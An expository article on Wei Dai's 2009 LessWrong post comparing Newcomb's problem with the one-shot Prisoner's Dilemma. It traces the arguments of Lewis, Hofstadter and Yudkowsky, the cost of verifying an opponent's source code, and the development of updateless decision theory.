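# Wei Dai's "Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma" (2009)

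## The two problems and the link between them before April 2009

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, published the short post *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* on 7 April 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and decision-making. The post concerns two puzzles from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In Newcomb's problem, a player faces a predictor who has already acted on a forecast of the player's choice. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose once, without communicating, and each does better by betraying the other. Philosophers have often treated the two as versions of a single problem, which suggests that anyone who trusts the predictor in the first should cooperate in the second. Dai had come to trust the predictor but was still not ready to cooperate.

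### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the first problem in 1960 but never published it. The philosopher Robert Nozick brought it into print in 1969. LessWrong's readers knew it best from *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and a main writer on the blog from which LessWrong grew. In his version, a superintelligence called Omega sets two boxes in front of a player and flies away. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Omega has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. It has predicted correctly in all 100 games observed so far.

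The case for taking both boxes rests on dominance. One option dominates another if it does better whatever the rest of the world is like. The opaque box already either contains the million or is empty. If it contains the million, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only the opaque box yields nothing. Taking both therefore yields $1,000 more in either case.

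The case for one box starts from the predictor's accuracy. Let p be the probability that the prediction matches the choice, whichever choice the player makes. Someone who takes one box can expect p × 1,000,000. Someone who takes both gets 1,000 for certain, plus the million whenever the predictor has erred. One box comes out ahead when

p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000,

which simplifies to 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. At 99 per cent accuracy the comparison is $990,000 against $11,000, but the argument doesn't need anything as impressive as Omega. A predictor scarcely better than a coin will do.

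Two theories of rational choice lie behind these arguments. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, counting only what the act causes. The player's choice can't change what Omega has already put in the box, so a causal theorist uses the same probability q that the million is there for both options. The expected payoff is then $1,000,000q for taking one box and $1,000,000q + $1,000 for taking two, so taking two is worth $1,000 more at every value of q. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, counting what the act is evidence for. Taking one box is very good news because it is strong evidence that the million is in it.

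Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would take the one box: "why fight a God-like being?" Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) uses causal reasoning for two kinds of predictor. It favors taking both boxes if the predictor is a human using statistics, but probably only one if it is a genie, because the choice might somehow affect the earlier prediction.

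Yudkowsky described two-boxing as the dominant view among decision theorists and rejected it because one-boxers end up richer. In a passage he quotes from James Joyce's *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, the causal theorist replies that a two-boxer may well wish to be the type of person for whom the predictor leaves a million but, being the other type, could never have got more than the thousand. Yudkowsky answered that Omega looks only at what the player will pick, however the player reaches that choice, and that an agent who envies somebody else's mere choice should just make that choice. Both camps agree that a player who can make a binding commitment before Omega's prediction should commit to one box, since the commitment would cause the million to be there. They disagree about a player who has made no commitment and is now looking at the boxes.

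### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The second problem, the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, has two players and no predictor. Each player either cooperates or defects. A player gets T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector, with T > R > P > S. In Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), T = 5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Defection dominates because it yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players reason this way, each gets 2, though each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

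In the usual story, police interrogate two criminals separately. Each faces a year in prison, and testifying takes a year off one's own sentence but adds two to the partner's. Yudkowsky called this story fake because readers have to pretend that they care nothing for the partner. Most people have some sense of fairness and would prefer mutual cooperation to going free while a partner serves three years, and with those preferences the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

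So Yudkowsky replaced the second prisoner with a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that values only the number of paperclips in its own universe. Four billion people have a fatal disease. The substance that cures it can also be used to make paperclips, and humanity can produce it only by working with the machine, and only once. If both cooperate, humanity saves 2 billion lives and the machine gains 2 paperclips. If both defect, humanity saves 1 billion lives and the machine gains 1 paperclip. If only one side defects, it gets 3 billion lives or 3 paperclips, and the other side gets nothing. Hardly anyone feels that the machine deserves its share, so a decent person can sincerely rank the outcomes T > R > P > S.

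Commenters objected that the entries in a payoff matrix already include whatever a player feels for the other, and that game theory courses teach this. Yudkowsky accepted the definition but complained that the prison story fails to convey it. Besides removing sympathy, the new story removes most of the ordinary reasons to suppose that the two players think alike, and the arguments connecting the dilemma to Newcomb's problem depend on such reasons.

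### Lewis's argument and Woodward's objection

Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the dilemma's payoffs as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's. The philosopher David Lewis (1979) went further in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, arguing that the two are the same problem and that every prisoners' dilemma contains two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner.

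Lewis first restates the Prisoner's Dilemma using the payoffs from Newcomb's Problem. Each prisoner may take a transparent box containing $1,000, which counts as defecting, or leave it, in which case the *other* prisoner receives $1 million. This is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prisoner receives the million if and only if the other leaves the other thousand, and nothing the prisoner does now affects whether that happens.

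Newcomb's problem shares the first two conditions. In place of the third, the player gets the million if and only if someone predicts that they will leave the thousand. Lewis removes this difference step by step. The prediction need not precede the choice, provided the choice can't influence it. Nobody even has to make a prediction. It is enough that the million depends on the outcome of some process from which one *could* predict the choice. The best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the player in a replica of the situation and seeing whether it takes its thousand. The most readily available replica is another person in the same situation, namely the other prisoner.

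Lewis answers the objection that another person makes a poor replica by saying that a poor one may be good enough. Suppose the player thinks the process will predict correctly with probability a if the player takes the thousand, and with probability b if the player leaves it. If K is the thousand and M the million, leaving the thousand has an expected value of b × M, and taking it has an expected value of K + (1 − a) × M. By evidential reasoning, leaving it is therefore better when a + b − 1 > K/M. If r is K/M, this means the average of a and b must exceed (1 + r)/2, which is again 0.5005 for a thousand and a million.

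The required match depends heavily on the stakes. Yudkowsky's payoffs also fit Lewis's construction, but the differences between the boxes are smaller, so the required match is much higher.

| Version | Transparent box | Opaque box | T, R, P, S | Match must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000; 1,000,000; 1,000; 0 | 0.5005 |
| Abstract payoffs | 2 | 3 | 5; 3; 2; 0 | 0.833 |
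| Billions of lives | 1 | 2 | 3; 2; 1; 0 | 0.75 |

A player who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the paperclip maximizer will make the same choice should defect on either theory. Lewis allows for this in a footnote, where he says that if the players are too unlike, or r is too high, every conception of rationality recommends defecting and there is no puzzle.

The identity of the two problems does not settle which answer is right. Lewis would take both boxes however reliable the predictor was, and would defect even if the prisoners were certain to decide alike, because his choice doesn't affect whether he gets the million and the thousand is extra either way. Someone who takes one box and cooperates is just as consistent. Lewis's argument rules out giving different answers to the two problems when the other prisoner's choice matches one's own as reliably as the predictor's forecast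 does. On the evidential view, someone who doubts that a stranger's choice will match their own can coherently take one box from Omega and defect against the stranger.

In *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* (2006), P. A. Woodward denied that the problems are the same. Woodward pointed out that the predictor's reputation comes from earlier rounds, so Newcomb's problem is the last of a series, whereas the prisoners meet once. Lewis had also remarked that Prisoners' Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". Woodward replied that the common ones, such as trade barriers between nations or pricing by two rival firms, recur, often with the same partner. In a recurring game, Woodward added, a player who takes the thousand every time does badly.

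Neither point undermines Lewis's claim that the two problems are identical. His argument needs a reason to trust the predictor, but that reason doesn't have to be a track record. Recurrence matters because defecting today can cause retaliation tomorrow, but this violates Lewis's second condition, that the player's choice cannot influence whether he gets the million. A recurring Newcomb's problem also violates that condition if the predictor learns from the player's past choices. Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, accepts Lewis's model and concludes that one should take one box if the game repeats indefinitely and both if it happens once. On that account, repetition changes both problems in the same way, which is hardly evidence that they differ. Woodward does weaken Lewis's closing suggestion that everyday dilemmas are everyday Newcomb problems,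 since most everyday dilemmas are not one-shot.

Woodward makes a better point almost in passing, which is that the other prisoner ranks the outcomes out of self-interest and can gain from cooperation, while the predictor seems to have no such ranking. This is irrelevant in Lewis's argument, where the decision depends only on how likely the two choices are to match. But the other party's motives can affect how a player estimates that likelihood. The other prisoner gains T instead of R by convincing the player that their choices will match and then defecting, and nothing in Newcomb's problem gives the predictor a similar motive. Woodward didn't develop the point this way, but Dai did three years later.

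### Players who reason alike

Lewis found no reason to act on the likeness between the players, but the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used it to argue for cooperating. In a 1983 column in *Scientific American*, Hofstadter described writing to twenty friends and asking each to make a single choice, cooperate or defect, that would apply against all the others. Each pairing paid both players $3 if they cooperated and $1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Hofstadter reasoned that if logic settles the answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same one. The players will therefore all cooperate or all defect, and since they do better if all cooperate, each should cooperate. Hofstadter called this superrationality.

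Six of the friends cooperated and fourteen defected. The cooperators got $15 each and the defectors $43, but everyone would have got $57 if all had cooperated. The result shows how little one can infer about other players' choices from knowing that they are clever and friendly, though it doesn't refute the argument, which is about players who all accept it. A commenter on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* also noticed that such reasoning assumes what it needs to prove, namely that mutual cooperation is a possible outcome for rational players.

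Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines a deterministic universe with perfect mirror symmetry, in which a person who throws a stone at a bird can be sure that a double is throwing one too. Neither throw causes the other, but the person can ensure the second by making the first. Leslie calls this "quasi-causation" and considers it just as good as causation for getting things done. Leslie then puts a player opposite a computer replica that has mirrored the player's every grimace, and gives each a button for cooperating and one for defecting. With an exact copy, the biconditional that the other player cooperates if and only if I do holds by construction. This rules out T and S and leaves a choice between R and P. Leslie cooperates, and would still do so with a replica that matched only 92 per cent of the time.

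Lewis would defect even here. The two philosophers agree that the choices will match and that neither choice causes the other, so no further fact about the replica could settle their dispute. They disagree about whether an agent should choose as if deciding for both itself and the replica.

By September 2008 Yudkowsky favored cooperation on one condition. When readers took the moral of the paperclip story to be defection, Yudkowsky replied, "I didn't say I would defect." The follow-up a day later, *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), had humanity and the machine play exactly 100 rounds. In its comments, Yudkowsky said he would cooperate with the paperclip maximizer if it would take one box in a Newcomb's problem with Yudkowsky as Omega. As in Lewis's construction, the human fills the machine's opaque box by cooperating, and does so only on a prediction that the machine will leave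 its thousand. Yudkowsky also wrote the condition as a formula using the biconditional, and later, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, set out a theory that derives both one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and mutual cooperation in the one-shot dilemma.

Readers questioned how anyone could know that the condition was true. A reader called simpleton argued that two perfectly rational optimizers who can verify each other's rationality are running equivalent computations, so each choice reveals the other, just as a computer that finds 2^3021377 − 1 to be prime can conclude that an identical computer a light year away will find the same. Allan Crossman conceded that this was probably right in such an extreme case, but replied that Yudkowsky's case was different, because humanity has no reason to think that the machine will do whatever humanity does. Another reader objected under the second post that you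 might be able to work out what the paperclip maximizer will do if you had its code, but you don't.

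## The post of 7 April 2009 and its argument

Seven months later, Wei Dai took up those readers' question of how a player could know that Yudkowsky's condition was true, and added a reason to think that finding out would take resources. The post continued a comment thread about Kinnaird's truels, a puzzle about duels among three people. Dai started from Yudkowsky's rule for the last round of a repeated dilemma.

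### The rule for the last round

The dilemma was the 100-round game in *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The best-known strategy for repeated dilemmas is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It works by threatening retaliation in the next round, but no round follows round 100, so two players who both understand this will defect in that round. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Yudkowsky didn't accept that 100 rounds of mutual defection could be the rational result, and in the comments he explained what he would do on the final move.

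Since nothing follows the last round, it amounts to a one-shot dilemma. Yudkowsky would cooperate in it exactly when he expected the biconditional to hold, that is, when he expected the paperclipper to cooperate if and only if he did. With E for "Eliezer cooperates" and P for "the paperclipper cooperates", the formula that Dai quotes is

E ↔ (P ↔ E).

Neither of them mentions that this formula goes wrong if the double arrow has its ordinary logical meaning, in which it is true whenever its two sides are both true or both false.

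| E | P | P ↔ E | E ↔ (P ↔ E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false |

The last column is identical to the column for P, so the formula, read as plain logic, means only that the paperclipper cooperates. Eliezer's move doesn't affect whether the formula is true, so he can't use it to decide what to do.

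Half of this problem had come up in the comments on *AI cooperation in practice*, a LessWrong post by the user cousin_it. A commenter had proposed a program that sets its own move by the same formula, and someone pointed out that it has no consistent solution against a "Defection Rock", a player that always defects. If the program cooperates, the moves differ and the formula requires it to defect, but if it defects, the moves match and the formula requires it to cooperate.

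The problem is that two players who both defect satisfy P ↔ E even if neither has ever heard of the other. Yudkowsky must have meant the stronger claim that the machine's choice depends on his, so that it would cooperate if he cooperated and defect if he defected. He can then apply the rule. He defects against a player who always defects or always cooperates, since neither player's move depends on his, and cooperates only with a conditional cooperator, an agent whose choice does depend on his in this way.

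The dependence can't be causal, because neither player sees the other's move before choosing. It has to be something like the link Leslie described between a person and a mirror-image double. Someone who counts only causal links will say that no opponent in a one-shot dilemma meets the condition, and will always defect.

The formula also omits the word "expected" from Yudkowsky's sentence. He said he would cooperate if he expected the biconditional to hold, and that expectation could be wrong.

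### What it costs to find out

Dai objects that the paperclipper gains by making Eliezer believe the biconditional and then defecting, so Eliezer has to spend resources on making sure that it is true, at least with high probability. Dai concludes that cooperation isn't possible if this uses up more resources than the players stand to gain from cooperating.

A player in Newcomb's problem has a similar motive to deceive, since the best outcome is to have Omega predict one box and then to take both. Whoever poses the problem can remove this difficulty by stipulating that Omega sees through any deception. Dai notes that game theorists make the opposite assumption in the standard analysis of the one-shot dilemma, namely that the players can't convince each other of the biconditional, or that doing so would take too many resources. This difference is enough to make taking one box consistent with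 defecting against a stranger. One commenter, mitechka, compared the debate over Newcomb's problem to a rationalist witnessing a miracle and having to revise a whole world view to fit it in, whereas the Prisoner's Dilemma involves no such miracle.

Dai's description of game theory is slightly off, though, because the dominance argument doesn't require the players to be isolated. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the police hold the two suspects in separate cells, which keeps them from convincing each other. But the argument works just as well for a player who knows exactly what the other will do, provided that the other's move stays the same whichever way the player chooses. A causal theorist would defect even with effortless and perfect proof that the other player was a conditional cooperator, as Lewis would against an exact copy, so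 making proof easier helps only players who would cooperate if they had it.

For those players, the question is how much proof is worth buying. Dai gives no numbers, but a simple model can supply them. Suppose the other player is a conditional cooperator with probability q and otherwise a deceiver, who defects whatever happens. Defecting yields P against either. Cooperating yields R against the conditional cooperator and S against the deceiver. Cooperating without any check is therefore better when

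qR + (1 − q)S > P, or q > (P − S)/(R − S).

If T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 2 and 0, as in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, q must exceed 2/3. If they are 6, 5, 1 and 0, q need only exceed 1/5, because there is much more to gain from mutual cooperation and less to lose from betrayal. Lewis's condition, a + b − 1 > K/M, gives the same thresholds. In this model a player who defects is sure to meet defection, so a is 1, b is q, and the condition becomes q > K/M. K and M, the amounts in the boxes in Lewis's version, are 2 and 3 for the first game and 1 and 5 for the second.

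A player who buys a perfect check before choosing will cooperate with a conditional cooperator and defect against a deceiver, for an average payoff of qR + (1 − q)P before subtracting the check's price. At q = 1/2 and payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, this average is 2.5. Without the check the player would defect and get 2, so the check is worth at most 0.5.

| q | Best move without a check (5, 3, 2, 0) | Value of a perfect check | Best move without a check (6, 5, 1, 0) | Value of a perfect check |
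|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Defect | 0.1 | Defect | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | Defect | 0.5 | Cooperate | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | Cooperate | 0.2 | Cooperate | 0.1 |

Dai compares the cost of checking with the whole gain from cooperation, which is R − P, or 1 point with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0. This comparison overstates the value of checking, since a check that exposes a deceiver leads to no cooperation. At q = 1/2, a check that costs 0.7 isn't worthwhile, even though it costs less than the 1 point that cooperation would bring. But the claim that cooperation is impossible without an affordable check is too strong, because a player who already thinks the other is probably a conditional cooperator can cooperate without checking.

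That kind of trust is hard to sustain. A deceiver who meets someone who cooperates without checking gets 5, where a conditional cooperator would get 3. If agents tend to copy whichever strategy scores highest, deceivers multiply and q falls. Once q drops below 2/3, nobody should cooperate without checking. A check is worth most at that threshold, about 0.67 of a point. If checking lowers an agent's score by more than that, cooperation collapses, much as Dai feared.

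Multiplying every payoff by a thousand doesn't change the threshold for q, but it makes a check worth a thousand times as much. In Yudkowsky's story, at q = 1/2, a perfect check on the paperclip maximizer is worth half a billion lives, which would justify a very thorough investigation.

### Freeman's protocol and cheaper checks

Dai thought some kinds of agents could probably convince each other if they had enough to gain. In 2008 Dai had asked on SL4, a mailing list, how superintelligences could prove their source code to one another. An agent can't do this just by sending a copy of its program, because it could send one program and run another.

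Tim Freeman suggested a way around this. Suppose that agent A wants to prove to agent B that it runs source code S. They jointly monitor a manufacturing process that builds a new agent, A′, and both see that A′ runs S. Then A shuts down and hands over all its resources to A′. Joint monitoring keeps A from secretly adding anything to A′. The shutdown and handover are needed because B has never verified the old A's code, and the old A could otherwise still act.

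The procedure does not show whether A was a deceiver before the rebuild. A deceiver could still agree to it, because from then on B deals only with A′. In effect, Freeman's protocol lets an agent bind itself. A causal decision theorist has no reason to object, just as with a commitment made before Omega's prediction, because the rebuild causes B to cooperate. The protocol would therefore let superintelligences cooperate whether or not they accepted Yudkowsky's reasons for cooperating.

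The procedure also requires a lot from both players. A has to give up its own existence and everything it owns, and B has to understand the factory well enough to catch any tampering. If B must prove its code as well, they have to repeat the process with the roles reversed. Dai concluded that even superintelligences might be unable to cooperate in a one-shot dilemma "unless the stakes are pretty high", and asked whether anyone knew of less demanding methods, preferably ones that humans could use too.

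In the comments on Dai's post, a reader called loqi replied that Freeman's process is burdensome only if every pair of agents must repeat it. Hardware with remote attestation, which lets a distant party verify what software a machine is running, could greatly reduce the burden. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs but would need only a hundred equipped machines. loqi gave a system called RPOW as an example, then noticed that its creator, Hal Finney, also commented on LessWrong. Finney confirmed this and described his interest in trusted computing as partly "a sort of prelude or prototype" for the time when we can prove things about our source code to one another. Another reader, Paul Crowley, asked whether ordinary Linux machines with a security chip could do the same any time soon, but got no answer.

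Attestation is less demanding because the players trust the hardware's manufacturer instead. It shows only which program is running, so the other player still has to work out whether that program is a conditional cooperator. loqi acknowledged that attestation is useless for humans.

MichaelHoward proposed studying the other agent's origins. If there is good reason to believe a superintelligence successfully extrapolates its creators' values, one could simulate those creators a few million times while they think about the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem. This would take far less computing material than a mutual rebuild. MrHen objected that this replaces one problem with two, because one would then have to know whether the extrapolation succeeded and whether the creators' claims about their values are true. MichaelHoward replied that nobody needs to trust the creators' claims, because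 the creators wouldn't know they were in a simulation and would just be "discussing one-shot PD on some blog." MichaelHoward also suggested checking the extrapolation by simulating the birth of the superintelligence too, starting a few decades earlier.

MichaelHoward says this still requires verifying that each side treats the simulated creators ethically and that the data the two sides exchange about their births are accurate. Verifying the data raises Dai's original problem again, because a paperclip maximizer that would lie about its source code would also lie about its history, and even a careful simulation of a false history gives a false answer.

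MrHen also proposed a procedure, in which both players choose, see each other's choices, and may then switch. This repeats until both are content to stay, and only then do the choices count. Anyone who sees the other player defect can defect in response, so nobody who cooperates risks exploitation, and MrHen took this to be a direct answer to Dai's question. A commenter called gjm replied that it answers the question by replacing the Prisoner's Dilemma with an entirely different game, one without the awkward feature that makes the dilemma interesting. That seems right, because under MrHen's rules a player's defection causes the other to defect before the choices count, and the biconditional becomes true through ordinary retaliation. Freeman's protocol also adds something to the game, but the final moves remain simultaneous and unseen. The players inspect only each other's way of deciding,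 which is what Dai wanted them to be able to do.

### Short games and long reputations

Yudkowsky had said that truly one-shot dilemmas are very rare in real life, much as Woodward had complained about Lewis's examples. Dai ends the post by agreeing, but adds that the same problem arises in an indefinitely repeated game when tit for tat can't work because the game is too likely to end after the current round or the players care too little about later rounds.

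With payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, tit for tat deters a single defection only if the chance of another round is above 2/3. A player who defects once against tit for tat and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 instead of 3 in the current round, then 0 instead of 3 in the next, when the other player retaliates. The gain of 2 is certain, but the loss of 3 occurs only if there is a next round. If each round has an even chance of being the last, the threat of retaliation is too weak, and the players need some other reason to trust each other. The same is true if the game is certain to continue but they value the next round's payoffs at only half of this round's. Dai's problem is therefore much more common than the strictly one-shot dilemma.

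The comment by saturn came closest to a method that humans could use. In saturn's example, a player is about to face Jeffreyssai, a character from Yudkowsky's fiction, in a one-shot dilemma. Jeffreyssai has already played one-shot dilemmas against humans, cats and dogs, paperclip maximizers and aliens. Both players defected in 87 per cent of those games, both cooperated in 12 per cent, and only one cooperated in 1 per cent. It seemed obvious to saturn that the player should cooperate.

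The 99 per cent rate of matching moves proves little, because someone who always defects will also match nearly every opponent if nearly every opponent defects. Jeffreyssai's treatment of those who cooperated matters more. In every hundred games, at least 12 opponents cooperated and got cooperation back, and at most one cooperated and met defection. In the worst case, then, 12 of 13 cooperators got cooperation back. If that rate carries over to the next game, q is about 0.92, well above 2/3.

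Jordan objected that playing enough public one-shot games is essentially the same as playing a repeated game, and that if true one-shot games are rare, there won't be enough of a record. In saturn's view the two are quite different, because players in an ordinary repeated game cooperate only to avoid retaliation, which requires the number of rounds to be infinite, or large and unknown. Players who know that they both take one box can cooperate even in a single round, because each acts as an imperfect Omega for the other. A public record is just the most obvious way for humans to learn this about each other. Other credible signals would also work, such as evidence of having taken one box in the past, and with the right payoffs any accuracy better than chance could be enough.

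Dai is a counterexample to the last suggestion, because he would take one box but was still not ready to cooperate. In a later reply, he explained why the record of past games doesn't settle the matter either. Jeffreyssai may have cooperated because of a decision theory that cooperates whenever the biconditional holds, or only to make others believe in such a theory. These two motives would lead to different choices in a game whose outcome stayed private.

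So Jordan was right, at least about what the record can prove. With payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, someone who publicly betrays a cooperator gains 2 points once and loses 1 point in every later game where a forewarned opponent defects instead of cooperating. Anyone who expects more than two such games does better by cooperating, whatever their decision theory. A purely selfish player with many games ahead could build exactly the record that saturn describes and then defect in the first game that nobody else will hear about.

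## From the post to updateless decision theory, 2009 to 2010

Over the next few months Dai pursued the question in LessWrong comment threads, mostly with Yudkowsky and the commenter Vladimir Nesov, and in August he published his own decision theory. In April he had treated proof of an agent's source code as what makes cooperation possible, but he soon noticed that an agent could also use such a proof for extortion.

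### Proofs that one side can force on the other

The point came up in a discussion of Thomas Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict*. cousin_it had described a scheme, Freaky Fairness, that seemed to let causal decision theorists turn any game into a cooperative one if they could prove their code to each other. Dai replied that this depends on the kind of proof. If one AI can prove its code and the other can't credibly deny having received the proof, the first should rewrite itself to insist on an unfair deal and then send the proof. If its proof arrives first, a causal decision theorist has to accept the deal.

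Dai modeled the two kinds of proof as trustworthy devices. With a unilateral device, the prover enters a string, and the device forwards it to the receiver with a 1 if it is the prover's real code and a 0 otherwise. With a consensual device, both parties enter a string, and both get a 1 only if both strings match the prover's code. The consensual device doesn't help an extortionist, because the other side can decline to enter the extortionist's code. Dai concluded that Freaky Fairness requires consensual proof to be possible and unilateral proof to be impossible.

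cousin_it objected that a player could still cheat by being "out of town" when the 1 arrives. A player might submit an honest program but sabotage the tournament so that this program receives a garbled copy of its opponent's code. The opponent would cooperate, while the honest program would mistake it for a defector and play to win. Dai suggested that the programs ask each other what they believe, but a saboteur can block that message too.

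Dai then proposed an exchange of random bits over a secure channel, which the players can cut but can't read or alter. One program sends a 0 or a 1, and then each answers every bit with one of its own. Neither may send more 1s than it has received plus one. A program that receives N 1s before a time limit treats the other as a cooperator, and otherwise as a defector. The numbers of 1s the two programs have received never differ by more than one, so cutting the channel helps a cheat only in the short interval when one program has its N and the other is still one short. The timing of that interval varies by an amount that grows with √N, so a cheat's chance of cutting the channel during it shrinks roughly as 1/√N and is very small when N is large.

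The exchange confirms to both programs that the proof succeeded. They still need a way to prove what their code is, which the tournament provided automatically but which took substantial resources in the April post.

In the same thread Nesov suggested a different remedy. Before deciding, an agent should set aside everything it has observed, settle on a rule of the form "if X, then A, else B", and only then recall whether X is true. Dai agreed that this helps an agent dealing with Omega, with copies of itself or with a counterpart in another possible world. But he said an agent that merely claims to decide this way shouldn't be trusted, because it gains by lying. He asked for a specific scenario in which the idea helps AIs that don't start out thinking they are copies of each other.

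### Choosing an output

Yudkowsky had been mentioning his timeless decision theory (TDT) for months without publishing it. Dai saw little hope that it would appear soon, so he combined ideas from the forum with a few of his own in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on 13 August 2009. The proposal later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

Dai considers an agent with source code S (not the payoff S). The agent receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. If S returns Y on input X, then every program that runs S on X gets Y. The choice also affects programs that never run S but contain something logically related to it, such as a different program that always gives the same output or one that returns only the first bit of S's output.

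On this view, the physical universe is a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent cares about a list of such world programs and has a utility function over the ways they might run. For each possible Y, a "mathematical intuition" module assigns a probability to each way the programs might run. The agent then returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

In Newcomb's problem, the world program fills the opaque box according to Omega's prediction and then runs S to get its choice. If Omega predicts by simulating S, the program runs S twice and gets the same output both times. Returning "one box" yields $1,000,000 and returning "two boxes" yields $1,000, so S takes one box. If Omega uses some other method, the module has to estimate how the prediction depends on S's output.

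In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the world program runs S for one player and some other program for the opponent. If the opponent is also running S on the same input, both make the same move, so S cooperates. Otherwise, let c be the probability that the opponent cooperates if S returns "cooperate", and d the probability if S returns "defect". By the same arithmetic as in Lewis's condition, cooperating is better when c − d > 0.2 with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, or when c − d > 2/3 with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0. If the opponent's move doesn't depend on S's output, then c = d and S defects in either game, however likely the opponent is to cooperate.

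The April question therefore remains, now as the question of how large c − d is when the opponent runs different code. The theory doesn't settle this, because Dai left the module as a placeholder and called the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem. He later found a case in which a better module leads to a worse outcome. Suppose two similar but not identical agents play the dilemma in turn, and the second has enough computing power to simulate the first completely. Once the second player has computed the first player's move, it is certain of that move, so c equals d and it defects. The first player expects this and defects too. Dai added this case to his list of unsolved problems.

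Dai's post prompted Yudkowsky to publish a summary of his own theory, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, within a week. Under TDT, an agent chooses as though it controlled the output of the computation it runs, wherever that computation is run. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that both compute 123 × 456. Someone who knows exactly how both were set up, but doesn't know the product, will learn from the Mars display that the Venus display also reads 56,088. An ordinary causal graph can't represent this, because it treats the two displays as independent once the starting states are known. Yudkowsky adds a node for the unknown result of the computation, with both displays depending on it. A TDT agent treats its own decision as such a node and works out what would follow from each value it could take.

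TDT handles exact copies and simulations well, but Yudkowsky admits that it is incomplete for computations "uncertainly correlated to other computations" and for those that reason about others without simulating them exactly. Two strangers in a Prisoner's Dilemma are in that position.

UDT is named for not updating on observations, which matters in Nesov's counterfactual mugging but not in Newcomb's problem or the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In Dai's version of the mugging, the agent starts with $100 and Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it expects only to lose $100 by paying. UDT keeps using the original probabilities, so if Omega is reliable, an agent that would pay ends up with $5,050 on average,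 compared with $100 for one that would refuse. Yudkowsky wrote that he still didn't know how to handle this case and that TDT wasn't built for such problems.

### The correction of February 2010

Dai's first version had a bug. It picks the best output for the input it has received, so copies of one agent can fail to coordinate. Suppose one copy receives the input 1 and another receives 2, and both win a prize only if one answers A and the other B. Each copy has to guess what the other will do with a different input, and since their situations are symmetrical, the same reasoning may well lead both to answer A.

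Dai's fix, UDT1.1, appeared on 18 February 2010, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets it out formally. Let f be a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, M(f, E) the probability that the module assigns to the outcome E if the agent implements f, and U(E) the utility of that outcome. The agent first computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

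for every f, without looking at its input. It then takes the mapping with the highest score, f*, and returns f*(X). In the example there are four mappings, and two of them win. Both copies run the same calculation and break the tie the same way, so they settle on the same winning mapping, and each carries out its own part.

Copies can do this because they share a program. A stranger with different code doesn't implement f, and how it responds to f still depends on M. McAllister notes that Dai doesn't specify M in detail.

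### Two AIs with hidden code

In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai tested the new ideas on the case that had bothered him in April. Omega asks two people, each at least as skilled as Yudkowsky and Nesov, to design an AI. The AIs face one-player challenges such as Newcomb's problem, then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each other with their source code hidden. Each designer receives their own AI's total score.

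Dai thought the designers would defect if they played the game themselves, so they should make their AIs defect, even if that meant adding an exception to the algorithm. He disliked exceptions and looked for a general rule with the same effect. The AI could work out which lookup table its creator would have written with unlimited time, listing the best output for every possible input. Dai conjectured that an AI built this way by a causal decision theorist would take one box from Omega and defect against the other AI.

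Yudkowsky replied that TDT needs no exception because a TDT agent never cooperates unconditionally, even with another TDT agent. It cooperates only if choosing to do so makes the other algorithm's cooperation "sufficiently more likely", given the payoffs, which is the same condition as c − d > 0.2. If the opponent's move doesn't depend on the agent's, the agent defects, as its designer would want.

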